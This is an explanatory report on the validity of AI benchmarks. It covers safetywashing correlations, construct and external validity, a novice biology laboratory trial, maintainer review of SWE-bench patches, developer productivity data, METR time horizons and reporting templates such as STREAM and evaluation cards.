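A correlation with general ability helps in predicting another skill, but it is a problem for a test meant to measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything that ordinary capability benchmarks did not. They worried about what they called safetywashing, in which a company trains a larger model, sees its safety scores rise and advertises the result as progress in safety.

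They gave each model a capability score, using the first principal component of its results on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. This component explained 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which had no training as assistants. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer.

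Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability in the chat models. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in 80 conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users choose between two anonymous models. The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench looked like another capability benchmark. MT-Bench also had a correlation of 0.80 with the amount of computation used in training.

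These two results aren't very surprising, because people prefer correct and useful answers, and stronger models give more of them. The results are a reason not to call such preferences a measure of safety, but they don't discredit every safety test. Ren and colleagues found that many of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated with capability, while others didn't, and that it was hard to predict which would. They therefore recommend that designers of new safety benchmarks report their benchmark's correlation with capability.

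Some kinds of safety improve with ability, so a safety benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety. A model that understands medicine better, for example, will give dangerous advice by accident less often. But the benchmark can't by itself separate the effect of safety work from the effect of a stronger model. An evaluator could do that by comparing models of equal capability. If models at a given level usually score 60% on a safety test and one of them scores 75%, the extra 15 points are better evidence of safety work than the 75% is.

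A low correlation isn't enough either, because a test that produced random numbers would also have one. With few models, as in Sehwag and colleagues' later test of forbidden tools, a low correlation may also be due to chance. Neither a high correlation nor a low one justifies inferring a model's safety from its capability score, and an average tendency across 26 models is weak evidence about the one that a company is about to release.

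### What does the word "reasoning" commit an evaluator to?

So far, relations between abilities have been something to discover after testing. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues that these relations are part of what a word like "reasoning" means. People expect someone who reasons well to solve mathematical problems and follow a complicated legal case, and usually to have a good memory and broad knowledge. They carry these expectations over to language models. An evaluator who says that a model can reason is therefore making predictions about its other abilities, which a reasoning benchmark alone can't test.

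Freiesleben compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. The table applies each to the 75% olympiad score from the beginning of this report.

| Account | Main proponents | What it asks about the score | Difficulty for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Borsboom | Does an ability to reason exist inside the model, and do differences in it cause differences in scores? | Nobody has found such an ability inside a model |
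| Argument-based | Messick, Kane | Does the evidence support the conclusion that someone wants to draw from the score? | It doesn't say much about what reasoning is |
| Nomological | Cronbach, Meehl | Is the score related to other abilities as a theory of reasoning predicts? | The best available theory describes people |

The causal account holds that a test is valid if the capability it measures exists and causes the scores, as temperature makes the liquid in a thermometer rise. Researchers have found mechanisms inside language models for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but Freiesleben thinks this falls well short of finding reasoning. He thinks words for capabilities still help people describe and predict what models do, even if no single part of the network corresponds to them. He therefore considers it too strict to say that nobody should claim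 to measure reasoning in a model, as a supporter of the account could reply.

The definition of validity used so far comes from the argument-based account, which requires no assumption about what exists inside the model. Freiesleben objects that a researcher can't judge the evidence for "this model can reason" without first knowing what the claim means. Kane himself accepted that abstract qualities usually need a theory of how they relate to one another. Researchers can therefore use the two accounts together, the argument-based one to focus on the conclusion and the nomological one to give the terms in it meaning.

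A nomological network is a theory of how abilities should relate to each other and to observable tasks. Freiesleben recommends specifying this network before writing any test. For reasoning, researchers could start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities and write a benchmark for each narrow task it includes, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism. They would combine these into a reasoning score, calculate it for many models and compare its correlations with those the theory predicts. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, which would be unexpected under the human theory. When results conflict with the theory in this way, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since their designers have only recently begun to validate them carefully.

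The effect of size makes this check hard to apply. In his example, reasoning should be unrelated to emotional intelligence. But if larger and newer models do better at nearly everything, those two scores will probably correlate whatever the tests measure. Almost any pair of benchmarks would then pass a check that requires a positive correlation and fail one that requires no correlation. Researchers would have to compare models of similar size and date, or remove these effects statistically as Kearns did, before they could learn much about reasoning from the pattern of correlations.

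The expected correlations could also appear without the abilities they are meant to show. If some models saw more of the reasoning and working memory test questions during training, the two scores would rise together even if the models had neither ability. Freiesleben accepts that correlations can't establish a cause, but says they should at least be present if the cause exists. The causal account is useful here even to someone who rejects its view of what exists, because changing a mechanism inside the network and measuring the effect on the score can rule out explanations that correlations can't.

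None of this invalidates tests of a single capability. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adopts the argument-based account and shows that three conditions are enough to infer how a model will do on new items of the same kind: the test items played no part in building the model, they are a random sample of that kind, and there are enough of them. The evaluator doesn't need a theory of how abilities are related. To infer progress on a broader task, such as recognising images in general, the evaluator also needs evidence that the benchmark represents that task.

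Freiesleben's argument therefore implies that a more ambitious label requires more evidence. AISI could report that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts without knowing how hacking relates to memory or mathematics. But an evaluator who wants to claim that a model can reason has to test many models on many abilities. This is easier than it would be with people, because a model can take any number of tests. An evaluator without the resources to do this can still publish the same benchmark as a test of continuing number sequences, if that is what its items involve.

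## Does success on a test carry over to practical work?

A test of continuing number sequences can predict how a model will do on more number sequences, but most practical work differs from any test. External validity is the degree to which a result still holds when conditions that the test kept fixed vary. Salaudeen and colleagues thought it reasonable to infer success on textbook algebra from success on olympiad problems, and that inference depends on external validity.

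Anything an evaluator removes, supplies or holds fixed may be different in practical work. If the evaluator supplied the text of a statute, a lawyer using the model may have to find it first. AISI's simulated company network had no defenders, but a real network might. These choices can make a test an accurate measure of skill but a poor predictor of performance in practice. The test may overstate that performance or understate it. For example, a test that allows one attempt and no questions may be harder than a job where the model can ask for help.

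To check external validity, researchers need results from outside the test. They have gathered such results in biology by watching people work in a laboratory, and in software by asking maintainers to review code and counting what developers release.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best language models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. Governments and AI companies worry that such models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. But benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench test only a model's written answers.

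The written questions don't test manual skill or knowledge that people acquire by practice, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. They also don't measure how well a user can work with the system. Experts write the questions in precise technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

To find out how much this matters, Hong and colleagues ran the randomised laboratory trial mentioned earlier, in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off, so they can't explain a poor result. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory produces a virus from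 its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used a model.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Someone who had seen only the written scores would probably have expected the group with models to do much better.

This result doesn't show that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without a model and 40.4% with one. Because so few people finished, the trial had little chance of detecting a smaller benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

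The separate tasks showed signs of a benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and the group with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. A benefit in one task can easily go unnoticed in the number of people who complete all three. Suppose the models made success at growing cells 1.25 times as likely and didn't affect the other tasks. If the tasks were independent, completion of all three would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one extra person out of 77.

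The researchers therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that a model would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. Given the data and their statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability that it is above 1. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would be. For these models and these users, a modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely.

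### Did the models or their users fall short?

Some of the mistakes came from the models, which frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the DNA assembly task. But the participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded an image, for example, though a photograph might have helped with problems that are hard to describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to explain in text.

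People who used the models heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so telling novices to ask more questions might not help. Hong and colleagues suggest that skilful prompting may require more than the four hours of training they gave. Experts could put the participants' problems to the same models to test whether the models were unable to answer correctly or the novices prompted them poorly. If the experts received correct answers, the novices had failed to draw out information that the models could provide.

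Participants in the trial worked in a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials or combine the separate tasks into one project, which made their work easier than a real project. But they could use the models only during four-hour sessions, and a determined person might practise for much longer than eight weeks.

The results also do not apply to models from 2026. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and users may have become better at working with them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. A developer would have to run a new trial to learn how much a new model helps novices.

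### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

In software, researchers can apply the test and the practical standard to the same work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, a model writes a proposed code change, called a patch, and an automatic grader runs tests on it. The grader doesn't check style, documentation or whether the patch includes its own tests. A project's maintainers usually also consider these when deciding whether to merge a patch.

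In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. The models ranged from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

Of the 296 patches, 265 passed the automatic tests. The five models each attempted 95 problems, so their pass rate was about 56% (265 of 475). The maintainers' approval rate was about 35 percentage points lower, or roughly 21%.

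Some of that difference is due to inconsistent reviewing. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the models' approval rates by 0.68, which raises the average from about 21% to a little over 30%. After this adjustment, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainer approval rate is about 24 points, and roughly half of the patches that pass the tests would not be merged.

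The adjustment is reasonable but imprecise. It assumes that maintainers reject good patches from models as often as those from people, and that they never approve a bad one. The 68% figure comes from only 47 human patches, so its 95% margin of error is about 13 points. Across that range, the gap would run from about 18 to 30 points, which is still substantial.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the automatic tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches for 27 problems, and they found a valid patch for only one problem. Correcting for that error rate made little difference to the results.

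### Why the maintainers rejected patches

Maintainers could reject a patch because it was badly written, broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Bad style is a matter of external validity, since the automatic tests weren't meant to measure it. A patch that passes the tests without solving the problem is a more basic failure, because the tests were meant to check whether the problem was solved. Better tests could catch such patches, but judging readability may still require a person.

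The reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude Opus 4 gained few approvals over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. A maintainer could fix an untidy patch much faster than one that doesn't work, so models can make useful progress even when the approval rate barely changes.

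The blog Entropic Thoughts overlooked this when it used METR's approval rates to argue that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are also too few to establish a trend. METR found that approvals were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it calls this weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

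Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. An evaluator could test this by giving the models each project's style rules and one round of comments, then asking new reviewers to judge the revised patches.

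The review was generous to the models in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The new approval rates also may not apply to large pieces of work, since the human patches in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study of 18 tasks.

Researchers can also start from code that a project has already accepted. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged into OpenAI's Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026, and had three AI models estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of the days they worked. The changes had passed the project's own review, which answers METR's main concern. But the figures describe people working with AI, and they depend on the accuracy of the models'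 estimates.

### More code, but not as many more releases

Even a patch that a maintainer accepts is only part of a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and collaborate on code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with others who had been similarly active a year earlier. Using the earlier year reduced the risk that people in the comparison group were also using AI undetected.

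The table shows the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, and an interactive agent writes and edits code while the developer supervises.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% |
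| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Autonomous agents, which carry out a whole task without supervision, added a further 34% to commits. With all three kinds of tool together, commits rose by about 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The large increase in lines of code may partly reflect wordier code, but that can't explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

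More software didn't lead to more use either. In Apple's App Store, the number of new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have limited attention for them, and the data don't show which.

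These figures reflect whole workflows, which include developers, their colleagues, several tools and, in the app stores, the public, rather than one model's skill. A model could write perfect code and still have little effect on releases if nobody had time to review the code. But skill does affect some of the results. Among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the increase in commits grew sharply after the company released Claude Opus 4.5.

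The study was also not a randomised trial. Developers may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To estimate this bias, the researchers examined Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI, and found that commits were still 23% higher months after people adopted it. Some of that increase may be a real effect of Docker, but even if all of it is bias, most of the 109% increase for interactive agents remains. The developer data cover only public projects, so the effect inside companies could differ.

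### When another step is the bottleneck

A large gain in one step can have a small effect on the whole because the other steps still take time. Suppose coding takes 40% of the time on a project and becomes four times as fast, while everything else stays the same. The project then takes

0.6 + 0.4 / 4 = 0.7

of its former time. A 300% increase in coding speed has cut the total by only 30%, which would allow a team to finish about 43% more projects a year. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60% of its former time.

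The same model would have a much larger effect on someone who spends 90% of a project coding. That project would take 0.1 + 0.9 / 4, or about 33%, of its former time. The model's coding benchmark score is the same for both users, so to predict the practical effect they also need to know how much of their time they spend coding.

The tool can also create extra work. If checking and correcting the model's code added 35% of the original project time, the first project would take 105% of its former time despite the faster coding. Something like this may have happened in a METR trial in early 2025, in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 19% less productive. At the time, the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR says the gap between test results and maintainers' standards makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

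Demirer and colleagues use a more general model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with work done at the new one. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A while the work at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and σ measures how easily more output from the previous stage can replace work at the next. When σ is low, extra code is of little use without extra time to organise and review it. The researchers fitted the formula to the autocomplete results and obtained θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ is −3.

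Autocomplete increased the lines of code by 228%, so A is 3.28. The formula gives G = 1.54, a 54% increase at the next stage, close to the observed 51% increase in files. Even if the lines of code grew without limit, the increase at the next stage would be only 59%, so beyond a certain point faster coding adds little unless the later work also speeds up.

Demirer and colleagues describe this model as highly stylised. They assumed that θ and σ are the same at every stage, and they fitted both to a single set of results. If interactive agents helped only with writing lines of code, the formula would predict about 58% more files, but the observed increase was 187%. They infer from this gap that the agents also help directly with later stages, as one would expect of tools that can edit many files and run tests.

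The step that limits output can therefore change as tools improve. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports Demirer's advice that organisations shift resources towards merging, releasing and maintaining software. The same reasoning applies to evaluation. If reviewing code now limits how much software a team can release, a test of how well models review code would predict the team's output better than a harder test of how well they write it.

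## Why are narrow results read as verdicts on whole systems?

Suppose a model does well on such a test of code review. A manager who concludes that it is good at software, or simply that it is good, has dropped a qualification. Aristotle, in *On Sophistical Refutations*, described this mistake in the fourth century BC. His example is a man with black skin and white teeth. The man is white in respect of his teeth, and someone who leaves out "in respect of his teeth" can appear to prove that he is both white and not white. The argument has the form

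x is F in respect R; therefore x is F.

Logicians call this fallacy *secundum quid et simpliciter*, Latin for "in a certain respect and without qualification". People also make the mistake in reverse. Macagno (2022), in *Secundum Quid and the Pragmatics of Arguments*, gives the example of inferring that a good doctor must be good at repairing houses. The manager might make both mistakes in a row by going from "good at reviewing code" to "good", and then to "good at drafting contracts".

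Aristotle thought anyone could see through the argument about teeth. But he said the fallacy often passes unnoticed when people generally expect the unqualified statement to follow, or when opposite descriptions fit equally well, as with something half white and half black. Many AI models are similarly mixed, such as the models of early 2025 that were good at mathematics and very poor at operating a computer. Aristotle recommended comparing the conclusion with its opposite. Opposites can't both be true of a thing without qualification, but each can be true in a different respect. If a model is "capable" at some tasks and "incapable" at others, neither word is right by itself.

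### When dropping the qualification is harmless

A qualification can be dropped if the shorter statement, as people would normally understand it, is still true. A thirteenth-century treatise that scholars attribute to Thomas Aquinas points out that if Socrates runs quickly, he runs. "Quickly" adds a detail without removing anything from the meaning of "runs". Peter of Spain, a logician of the same period, gives the example "curly headed; therefore curly". But it doesn't follow that a man who is "white in respect of his teeth" is white, because people who call a man white normally mean his skin.

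AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete an attack on a simulated company network using up to 100 million tokens. A summary can omit the token limit if the claim is only that the model can complete the simulation, but not if readers want to know what an attack would cost. It needs to keep the word "simulated", because readers would normally assume that the network was real and perhaps had people defending it.

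Long lists of conditions make the fallacy easier to miss. According to Macagno, the *Dialectica Monacensis*, a logic book from the late twelfth century, observed that someone can drop one of a statement's qualifications and keep the rest without anybody noticing. The people who compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% named the models and the benchmark and left out only the harness.

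Inferring one ability from another can still be reasonable if the two usually go together and the person treats the inference as a guess.

### What people infer from one answer

Many human abilities go together. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly do long division, because they had to learn division first. A language model doesn't have to learn in that order. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a study by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people judged language models by what humans find difficult, even though this poorly predicted what the models could do. It also cites work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 could make management consultants perform worse on tasks it was bad at, even when these seemed similar to tasks it did well.

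In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly. Then they showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They didn't name any model, so a model's reputation couldn't affect the estimates. They call the relation between what people have seen a model do and what they expect it to do elsewhere the "human generalization function".

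They collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from academic subjects and law to logic puzzles. In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate. People evidently don't treat every correct answer as evidence of general ability. To find more pairs that changed people's estimates, the researchers repeatedly trained BERT, an early language model, to predict which pairs would. The full dataset therefore contains more changed estimates than random pairs would produce.

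People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given a pair of questions that changed people's minds and a pair that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. A method that used only whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time. BERT also predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). This makes sense when the first question is easy, because failing it suggests the system will also fail harder ones, while passing it reveals little.

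Some of the inferences people drew from a correct answer were wrong. Meta's Llama-2 (70B) correctly answered an economics question that required a calculation but failed a basic arithmetic problem. It also kept track of one player's position in a puzzle about a football team but failed a nearly identical question about another player. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

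### Why a stronger model could do worse

These mistaken expectations can cancel out a model's advantage. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model would do at least as well on any fixed test.

Suppose a user has 100 questions of each kind. After seeing the weaker model fail at calculus, the user gives it only the arithmetic and gets 100 correct answers. After seeing the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, the user trusts it with all 300 questions and gets 200 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, both models score 100. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the weaker model still scores 100 but the stronger one scores -700.

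The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models. They used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing one answer, and compared those beliefs with the models' results on 500 sampled pairs of questions. If a wrong answer costs α times as much as a right one is worth, a user should rely on the model only when the chance of a correct answer is at least

α / (1 + α).

This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569, where 1 is a perfect match. At the 99% threshold, it came last with 0.379, while Alpaca (7B), a much smaller model, came first with 0.392.

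A difference of 0.013 is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. People's estimated belief that the model would get those questions right averaged a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, so they would have been overconfident about both to nearly the same degree. All eight models are old, so their ranking has little bearing on current ones. The mathematical result is more durable. When one model dominates another in this way, and neither gets everything right or everything wrong, some choice of questions by users will make the weaker model perform better.

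### Do expectations carry over between tasks?

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested a related question with 240 people. Unlike in the earlier study, participants used a simulated assistant whose answers the researchers had written in advance. The assistant was right 30% of the time when correcting grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about images.

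Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, someone who finished a task believing the assistant was right 90% of the time would start the next about 18 to 24 points higher than someone who finished at 30%. Within each task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as fast as they would have under Bayes' rule, so a mistaken first impression could last for some time.

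Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That standard is too strict, because real models' scores in different fields tend to rise together. Some of the apparent carry-over may come from general optimism, since people who trusted automation more gave higher starting estimates. The experiment is better evidence that people form an overall impression of an assistant than that they are wrong to do so.

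Professionals may overgeneralise too. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests, but doesn't measure, that steady gains on benchmarks may lead practitioners to expect similar gains on untested work. It also cites evidence of the opposite mistake, in which people avoid an algorithmic forecaster after watching it perform, even when they have seen it beat a human.

### How people misread METR's time horizon

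METR's time horizon is especially easy to misread because it is expressed in hours. "Five hours" seems self-explanatory, while a reader who sees a score of 0.379 will probably look for an explanation. In the January 2026 note for METR mentioned earlier, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, corrected several misreadings he often sees.

Kwa explains that a model's five-hour time horizon is the amount of continuous human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. Some readers mistake it for the length of time the model can work alone.

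Another misreading is that people can delegate any task shorter than the horizon to the model. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are serious or hard to detect. Suppose a model has a five-hour horizon and its success rate follows METR's curve with β equal to 1. It would fail one in six one-hour tasks and reach 98% success only on tasks of about six minutes or less.

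Delegation can still save time when the model often fails, if instructing it and checking its work take little time. Suppose a person gives the model a five-hour task, spends half an hour on instructions and checking, and does the task themselves if the model fails. With a 50% success rate, the average time is 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 hours, a saving of two hours. If instructions and checking take three hours, the average rises to 5.5 hours, half an hour longer than doing the task without the model, even though the model's horizon is the same. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that people can automate, because a stronger model may fail less often but in ways that take longer to fix.

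People also treat the number as more exact than it is. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he doesn't know whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

METR can't solve the problem by publishing a 99% horizon instead. Kwa estimates that measuring one would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

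Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require them to work with others. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with no help at all. None of the tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, so the results can't show this.

Kwa still defends the time horizon as a way to estimate how fast models are improving at software and research tasks. Errors in individual task lengths matter less for this purpose because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. The original paper found that horizons doubled every six to seven months over the long run. According to the note, they then grew about sixfold in nine months, or doubled every three and a half months, so the long-run rate underestimated growth in that period.

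Publishing corrections may not help much. Kwa has expressed doubt in the press that the caveats survive as the results spread.

### Benchmarks that stand for general ability

The people who design and promote a benchmark can also encourage misreading. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) criticises AI researchers for treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones on the way to general ability. Its main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. It also discusses Microsoft's claims about its results on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE.

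"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" takes its title from a children's book in which Grover, a character from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum said to contain everything. Someone has to choose what goes into any such museum, and most of the world is left out. Similarly, a benchmark contains a limited set of tasks that its designers chose, so a high score can't by itself establish general skill at vision or language. Adding more tasks doesn't solve this problem if nobody has explained why those tasks represent the whole. Raji and colleagues don't reject benchmarks, but they want them to test well-defined tasks.

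Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a benchmark can be useful even if it fails to measure general ability. They reject the idea that a test must fully measure what its designers intended before anyone can learn from it. Designing a new test for every possible claim would be impractical, so they ask which claims existing tests can support. They don't oppose Raji and colleagues, whom they cite to support the point that exaggerated results damage the credibility of evaluation.

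They illustrate this with GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and three claims that someone might base on a high score:

| Claim about the system | What the claim adds to the test result |
|---|---|
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | New questions of the same kind |
| It can answer graduate-level questions in specialised sciences | Other sciences and other question formats |
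| It has general reasoning abilities that carry over beyond current human specialisms | An abstract ability and unfamiliar subjects |

GPQA gives reasonable support to the first claim, because experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts. But the questions may leave out some topics, and other formats would need separate testing. The third claim would need evidence that the questions measure reasoning and that this reasoning carries over to other subjects, which a GPQA score doesn't provide.

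Salaudeen and colleagues also give shared benchmarks some credit as measures of progress. A new training method that improves results on several benchmarks tends to improve results on new tasks too. This supports a claim about the method, but it doesn't show that a particular model has general ability.

Both papers can therefore be right about the same benchmark. Salaudeen and colleagues show careful readers how to draw a narrower conclusion, but this does little to stop developers from advertising the broader one. In 2024, for example, Anthropic presented its model's GPQA score as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning", although the benchmark's full name, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark, describes its questions and does not mention reasoning. Exaggeration can also affect regulation, since Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models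 by systemic risk.

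## How should the scope of a result be stated?

Evaluators use a scope statement to describe what they tested, under which conditions, and what the result does not cover. If every GPQA score came with a plain description of what the questions cover, fewer people would mistake it for a measure of general reasoning. Researchers have proposed several templates and governments have begun to issue guidance, but most published scores still come with very little of this information.

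### Model cards and STREAM

The most widely adopted template is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 for describing a new model's basic details, test results and risks. Leading companies now publish much longer versions under names such as "system card" and "model report". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that these vary greatly in how they describe tests of dangerous capabilities. A company may claim that a model scored above the human average without saying how expert those humans were. Or it may report a low score with too little detail for readers to tell whether the model lacked the ability, the evaluators elicited it poorly or safeguards interfered.

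McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and wrote a checklist, STREAM, to make these reports more complete. Version 1 has 28 questions in six groups. It covers only benchmarks about chemical and biological dangers, though the team thinks it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields.

| Group | Example of what a report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
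| Test design and grading | The number of questions, and how closely the graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version and the safeguards active during the test |
| Model performance | The number of runs and a measure of uncertainty |
| Comparison | How human experts scored, or why such a comparison wasn't feasible |
| Interpretation | What evidence would show that the conclusion was wrong |

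STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a full description of a bad test would score well. This limit is sensible because readers who know how a bad test worked can discount its result.

The rule for deciding whether a model has a capability does the most to limit what a developer can claim after a test. Suppose a developer announces beforehand that a score below 20% would rule out a dangerous skill, and the model then scores 35%. The developer can't easily say that only a score above 50% would have been worrying.

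### Saying what a higher score means

A report could satisfy STREAM without explaining what kind of ability a higher score represents. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state how they think abilities combine. They propose an "evaluation card" with four items: what a higher score means, whether the tasks draw on distinct skills, which influences the evaluator averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions would still hold under a different theory of the ability.

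They tested seven openly available language models on eight tasks to show that the choice of theory matters. One model was equally accurate at detecting sarcasm and at saying whether a list contained any words from a given category. But a method that accounts for each question's difficulty gave it a lower ability score for sarcasm, because those questions were easier. Whether the model was "equally good" at both tasks therefore depends on whether a higher score should mean more correct answers or success on harder questions.

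The theory also affected the estimates of social reasoning. Several models did badly at recommending films, and two analyses of the same answers differed in how they allowed for this. One allowed only for poor social reasoning, while the other also allowed for a lack of general knowledge and gave the models much higher scores for social reasoning.

The item about influences held fixed is there because more data can't correct for them. In simplified form, Jo and Wilson write a model's observed score as

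score = ability + s + r + g + random error,

where s is the effect of how the questions are worded, r the effect of settings such as randomness, and g the effect of the surrounding conversation. Asking more questions shrinks only the random error. Suppose a model's true success rate is 80%, but an awkward prompt reduces it to 70%. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 cuts the 95% margin of error from about 9 points to 0.9, yet the score stays 10 points too low. A narrow interval can therefore make a biased result look more trustworthy, unless the report also describes the prompt.

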